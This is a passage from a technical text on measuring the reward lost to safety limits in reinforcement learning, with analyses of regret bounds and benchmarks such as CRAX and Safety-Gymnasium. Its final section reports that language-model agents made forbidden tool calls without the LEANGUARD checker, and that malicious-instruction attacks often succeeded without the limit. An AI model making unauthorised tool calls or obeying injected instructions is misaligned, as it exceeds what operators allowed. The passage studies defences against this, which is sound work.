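Here Δ_c is the limit c̄ minus the highest safety value on the known safe routes, minus an allowance for random outcomes. The allowance bounds how much the safety value of a single action can vary with the state it leads to. If all states are safe and only actions can be dangerous, the allowance is zero.

Suppose the limit is 0.8 and the known routes reach 0.5. With no unsafe states, Δ_c is 0.3. An allowance of 0.1 for unsafe states lowers it to 0.2, and an allowance of 0.25 lowers it to 0.05. The drop from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the regret bound four times as large. The average regret per episode falls below ε after about d³H⁶/(ε²Δ_c²) episodes, so the same drop means the learner needs 16 times as many. Unsafe states thus raise the bound mainly by reducing Δ_c, and the effect is largest where outcomes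 are unpredictable.

Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

max{ dH√K/(16√2), H/(24Δ_c²) },

provided K is large enough. They conclude that the dependence on Δ_c is necessary, but the formula supports this only in part. With d = 5, H = 10 and Δ_c = 0.05, the second term is about 167, and the first overtakes it after roughly 5,700 episodes. From then on, the lower bound no longer depends on the margin. A small margin must therefore cost some reward at the start, but it is an open question whether it also has to slow learning throughout, as the upper bound allows.

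## Estimating the cost in practice and deciding whether to allow more policies

The episode counts above show only how much data a guarantee requires. To find out how much reward a real robot loses under a particular safety rule, an engineer has to bound or estimate the four parts of the loss without knowing any of the best values B_all, B_Π, B_safe and B_D.

### Bounding each part of the loss

Training gives only a lower bound on the best value in a policy class. If a learner finds a policy worth 9.6, the best value in its class is at least 9.6, apart from sampling error in the test episodes. Subtracting the training results for two classes can therefore overestimate or underestimate the loss in reward. To bound the loss, the engineer also needs an upper bound on the best value in one of the two classes.

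The engineer can get a lower bound on the safety cost by training an unrestricted learner in a simulator, which gives a lower bound on B_Π, and subtracting the dual bound on B_safe. In the earlier staircase calculation, B_Π was known to be 10 and the dual bound was 7, so the safety cost was at least 3. If the engineer knows only that an unrestricted learner earned 9.6, the lower bound is 2.6. If B_Π is known to be 10 and the best safe policy found earns 4.6, the safety cost is at most 10 − 4.6 = 5.4.

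In some problems, a solver can compute the best safe value exactly. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a benchmark built from operations research problems such as scheduling. Most of its tasks are deterministic, so an optimisation solver can find the highest reward that satisfies every constraint. A learner's shortfall from that reward does not include reward lost to the safety constraints, because the solver's solution satisfies the same constraints. For one task, the solver's calculation assumes perfect information about the future, so it gives only an upper bound, and part of the shortfall may be reward that no real policy could earn.

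To estimate the representation cost, the engineer can train a larger network without the safety limit and see whether it gets more reward. To estimate the certification cost, the engineer can collect more labels or measurements, recompute Π(D) and retrain. The certification cost may still be large even if the reward stops rising, as it was for the robot on the tiled floor that could never certify the fast speeds.

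Longer training and repeated runs help separate learning error from the rest of the loss in reward. If one run reaches a reward of 4.9 and a typical run reaches 4.2 within the same certified class, the typical run has a learning error of at least 0.7.

| Part of the loss | Practical comparison | Can the robot do it safely outside a simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation cost | Larger network against present network, both unrestricted | No |
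| Safety cost | Unrestricted learner against dual bound | No |
| Certification cost | Certified class before and after new evidence | Yes, if it gathers the evidence safely |
| Learning error | Longer training and more runs in the certified class | Yes |

### Mistaking learning error for the price of safety

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks that run fast enough for many repeated experiments. In one task, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Three safe methods based on PPO earned rewards between 25 and 34. After the researchers lowered a setting that limits how far PPO changes its policy in one update, all three earned about 81. Someone who saw only the first results could easily have blamed the safety limit for a loss of about 50 that came from poor tuning.

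A weak unrestricted learner causes the opposite mistake by hiding the reward lost to a limit. In another task, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the easiest version of this limit is not binding, because even unrestricted PPO stays within it. But in a separate comparison, they found that unrestricted SAC, another standard algorithm, exceeded the limit on the same task. Constrained SAC also earned 4,988, compared with 2,719 for constrained PPO. The limit may therefore reduce reward, and PPO may have been too weak to show it.

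If breaking the safety limit would raise the reward, a policy whose cost stays far below the limit has probably not reached the highest reward a safe policy can get. On two tasks with a cost limit of 25, constrained SAC had costs of only 5.4 and 0.4, while constrained PPO used most of the allowed cost and got more reward.

### Trying a looser or tighter limit

Retraining with a looser limit gives an estimate of how quickly the best safe value rises with the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier under cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. This agrees with the earlier result that the best safe value is a concave function of the limit when policies can be mixed. Such a test takes little time in simulation. One PPO run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes on a single graphics processor,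 so ten runs at each of three limits would take about six and a half hours.

Testing a looser limit in a real house permits more accidents. Testing a tighter one avoids this and still shows how much the looser limit could gain. Because the best safe value is concave in the limit, loosening the limit by some amount gains at most as much as tightening it by the same amount loses. At the staircase, tightening the limit from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the best safe value from 8 to 6.5, so loosening it to 0.03 can add at most 1.5; the actual gain is 0.25. The robot can run this test without exceeding its present limit, provided the learner stays within the limit while it trains. However, if the learner falls further short of the best safe value at the present limit than at the tighter one, the estimated maximum gain will be too low.

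### When safe data cannot evaluate a policy efficiently

Sometimes the engineer wants to know the value of a policy that the robot may not run freely. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, study how to collect data to estimate that value. They use the same kind of rule as conservative exploration but apply it to a safety score instead of reward, so the robot's running total of that score must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. Within that limit, the robot tries to minimize the mean squared error of its estimate.

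Their difficult example has a single step and three actions.

| Action | Average safety score | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Slightly safer action | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| Unsafe action | 0 | 0.25 |

Almost all the uncertainty is about the unsafe action. If the policy under evaluation picks each action equally often, the most accurate plan takes the unsafe action in 89% of trials. With α = 0.1, the safety rule permits the unsafe action in at most 25% of trials, and the mean squared error is about 3.3 times as large for the same number of trials. With α = 0.01, the error is about 27 times as large. More data reduce the error under both plans but leave the ratio unchanged.

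In easier environments, the excess error over the best plan can shrink in proportion to n^(−3/2), where n is the number of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that no safe method can achieve that rate here, even if it knows the variances in advance. The reward lost by restricting the learner to safe policies may therefore be hard to measure precisely when the unsafe policies have uncertain rewards, and a simulator may be the only practical option.

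The SaVeR algorithm is for the easier environments. It keeps a running safety balance and returns to the baseline whenever the balance is negative. Otherwise, after a period of exploration, it favours actions that the policy under evaluation takes often and whose rewards vary most. In four tests, including one with film ratings and one on a small grid, it had a lower error than a method that ran the policy under evaluation whenever the balance allowed.

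The theory is less useful for planning because it assumes known transition probabilities and a condition on the number of steps. The paper describes this condition as stricter when α is small, but the printed formula requires fewer steps as α falls. The rate also compares SaVeR with an upper bound on the error of the safe method that knows the variances, not with that method's actual error.

### Reading published comparisons

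In 2019, OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, followed in 2023 and is still widely used. *SGPC* (2026) tests two algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and cost limits of 25, 15 and 5. The paper's main comparison is with five other safe methods. Outperforming them is evidence of a smaller loss, but it does not show how much reward is lost because of the safety limit.

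An unrestricted learner provides a baseline for measuring the loss in reward. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two methods reduced cost by 91% compared with unrestricted SAC on one Safety-Gymnasium task, but kept only 14% and 20% of its reward. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, was about as safe and earned more, so the safety requirement does not explain the whole loss. A large percentage reduction can also leave the cost above the limit. On another task, unrestricted SAC had a cost of about 299, so a 91% reduction would leave about 27, above the usual limit of 25.

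Rewards are hard to compare if the methods break the cost limit at different rates. Tomilin and colleagues compare methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and count a method as the winner of a task only if it earns the highest reward while meeting the limit.

| Method | Tasks won, out of 24 | Share of tasks where it met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
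| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |

P3O earned the highest reward most often but broke the limit on almost three in ten tasks. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the limit on almost every task but rarely earned the highest reward. A ranking by average reward alone would not show how often each method broke the limit.

A method that "met the limit" did so on average over test episodes, and that average can hide a few episodes with very high cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero and reports both safety probability and average cost on harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Adding the safety probability is more informative, but the paper's results table can still mark a method as best on reward when its safety probability is only 50%.

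Final results also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four safe methods on a task that limits a humanoid's speed. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. Averaged over the whole of training, P3O's excess was larger than the limit itself.

All these comparisons are less certain with few seeds. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A 10% difference between two methods with five seeds each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

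### Whether to allow more policies

A larger class can contain a better policy but makes the best one harder to find. The earlier test of the four routes took about 4,000 episodes to guarantee a result within 1.0 unit of reward of the best. If the robot divides those episodes among 40 policies, each gets 100 and the guaranteed gap grows to 3.8. To improve the guaranteed result, the 36 new policies must raise the best value by more than 2.8. The actual learning error may be much smaller, especially if rewards vary little, so an engineer should also measure it in a simulator.

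Adding one good policy is often worthwhile. Raising the crash limit from 0 to 0.02 adds the corridor edge to the allowed policies and increases reward by 3 units, while the guaranteed gap grows by only about 0.2. The owner still has to decide whether that reward justifies one crash in every fifty episodes.

Adding policies to a certified class can also weaken the safety guarantee. If each new certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 added policies is unsafe can be as high as 5%. Stronger evidence for each policy can offset this, but it takes more data.

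### Finding out whether an improvement exists

Before running a wider search, an engineer may only want to know whether it could help. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares three tasks: finding the best policy, finding an improvement, and learning whether an improvement exists. The setting has a single decision, such as whether to use an old route or a new one in each of k kinds of house, and the data contain n trials of each route in each kind. An improvement must earn more than using either route everywhere, though it may leave some kinds of house undecided.

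An algorithm may decline to answer, but its probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most δ. Knowing the best policy is enough to tell whether it is an improvement, and having an improvement shows that one exists. Finding the best policy is therefore at least as hard as finding an improvement, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

The best policy is strictly harder to find than an improvement. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of the outcomes and τ the smallest difference between the routes that the algorithm must detect. Both tasks need at most

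8σ² log(2k/δ)/τ²

trials of each route in each kind of house, or about 214 if σ = 1, τ = 0.5, k = 20 and δ = 0.05. But this bound holds for the best policy only if the routes differ by at least τ in every kind of house. An improvement needs just one kind where the new route is clearly better and one where it is clearly worse. If the two routes are equally good somewhere, either choice is optimal there, but no amount of data can rule out a tiny advantage for one of them. An algorithm looking for the best policy must then keep declining to answer.

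Learning that an improvement exists can be easier still, because a test can combine weak evidence from many kinds of house. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and one comparison in each. If the new route helped nowhere, we would expect it to look better in at most about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 50. Now suppose it helps in 400 kinds and looks better in 360 of those. In the other 9,600 it is very slightly worse, but by chance it looks better in half of them, or 4,800. The total is 5,160, which is strong evidence that the new route helps somewhere. But it actually helps in only 7% of the kinds where it looks better, so the data do not show where to use it.

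Bastani and colleagues prove a gap of this sort for a specially constructed family of problems. When k is large enough, one trial of each route in each kind of house is enough to establish that an improvement exists, but the number of trials a "monotone" algorithm needs to find one grows with k. A monotone algorithm that chooses the new route in one kind of house must also choose it wherever the evidence for it is at least as strong. Whether other algorithms could close the gap is an open question. The proved lower bound also grows slowly, rising by a factor of less than 1.6 when the number of kinds of house goes from 1,000 to a million.

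The result supports running a test that needs few resources before deciding whether to widen a class. However, the algorithm's extra test can only confirm that widening the class would bring an improvement. Ruling one out still requires clear evidence in every kind of house. The bound from a tighter safety limit can help here by showing that loosening the limit would gain too little to matter. The extra test also doesn't measure the size of the improvement or check its safety, and it needs trials of the new route, which may have to come from a simulator.

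### A language-model agent with a proved limit

Engineers now place similar restrictions on language models that act through software tools. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed tool call, such as a refund or a change to a booking, before it runs. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The checker allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no rule forbids it and no evidence is missing. The paper proves that the checker's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules.

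Five Qwen models were tested on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Each model attempted 278 tasks under each condition.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 72.7% |
| Forbidden calls blocked without explanation | 68.9% |
| Forbidden calls blocked, with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

Without the restriction, the models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they carried out none. The loss of 3.8 percentage points without explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the loss of 1.8 points with them was not (p = 0.21). The second result is roughly compatible with any true effect from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1 point, so it does not show that the restriction causes no loss.

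A stricter limit on a second benchmark, DTap, reduced the completion of legitimate tasks much more. The models were allowed to read records but not to change anything. Attacks through direct malicious instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%. The lost tasks are mostly a safety cost if the owner wants no changes at all, but closer to a certification cost if the owner would accept approved changes, because the models had no way to get approval.

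The proof depends on correct rules and accurate information about the customer's account. It covers only tool calls, so it cannot prevent harmful advice in the text of a reply. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead has agents write code in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden effects. It also reports no significant loss of performance on τ²-bench or on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Lite.

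### What a claim of "near-optimal and safe" must state

- The class of policies used for comparison, and the evidence for its best value.
- The safety rule, and whether it applies to every action, to every episode or only on average.
- Whether the guarantee covers training, the returned policy or both.
- The permitted error in reward and in safety, the chance that the guarantee fails, and the assumptions behind it.
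- For an experiment, the unrestricted reward, the violation rate and the number of independent runs.
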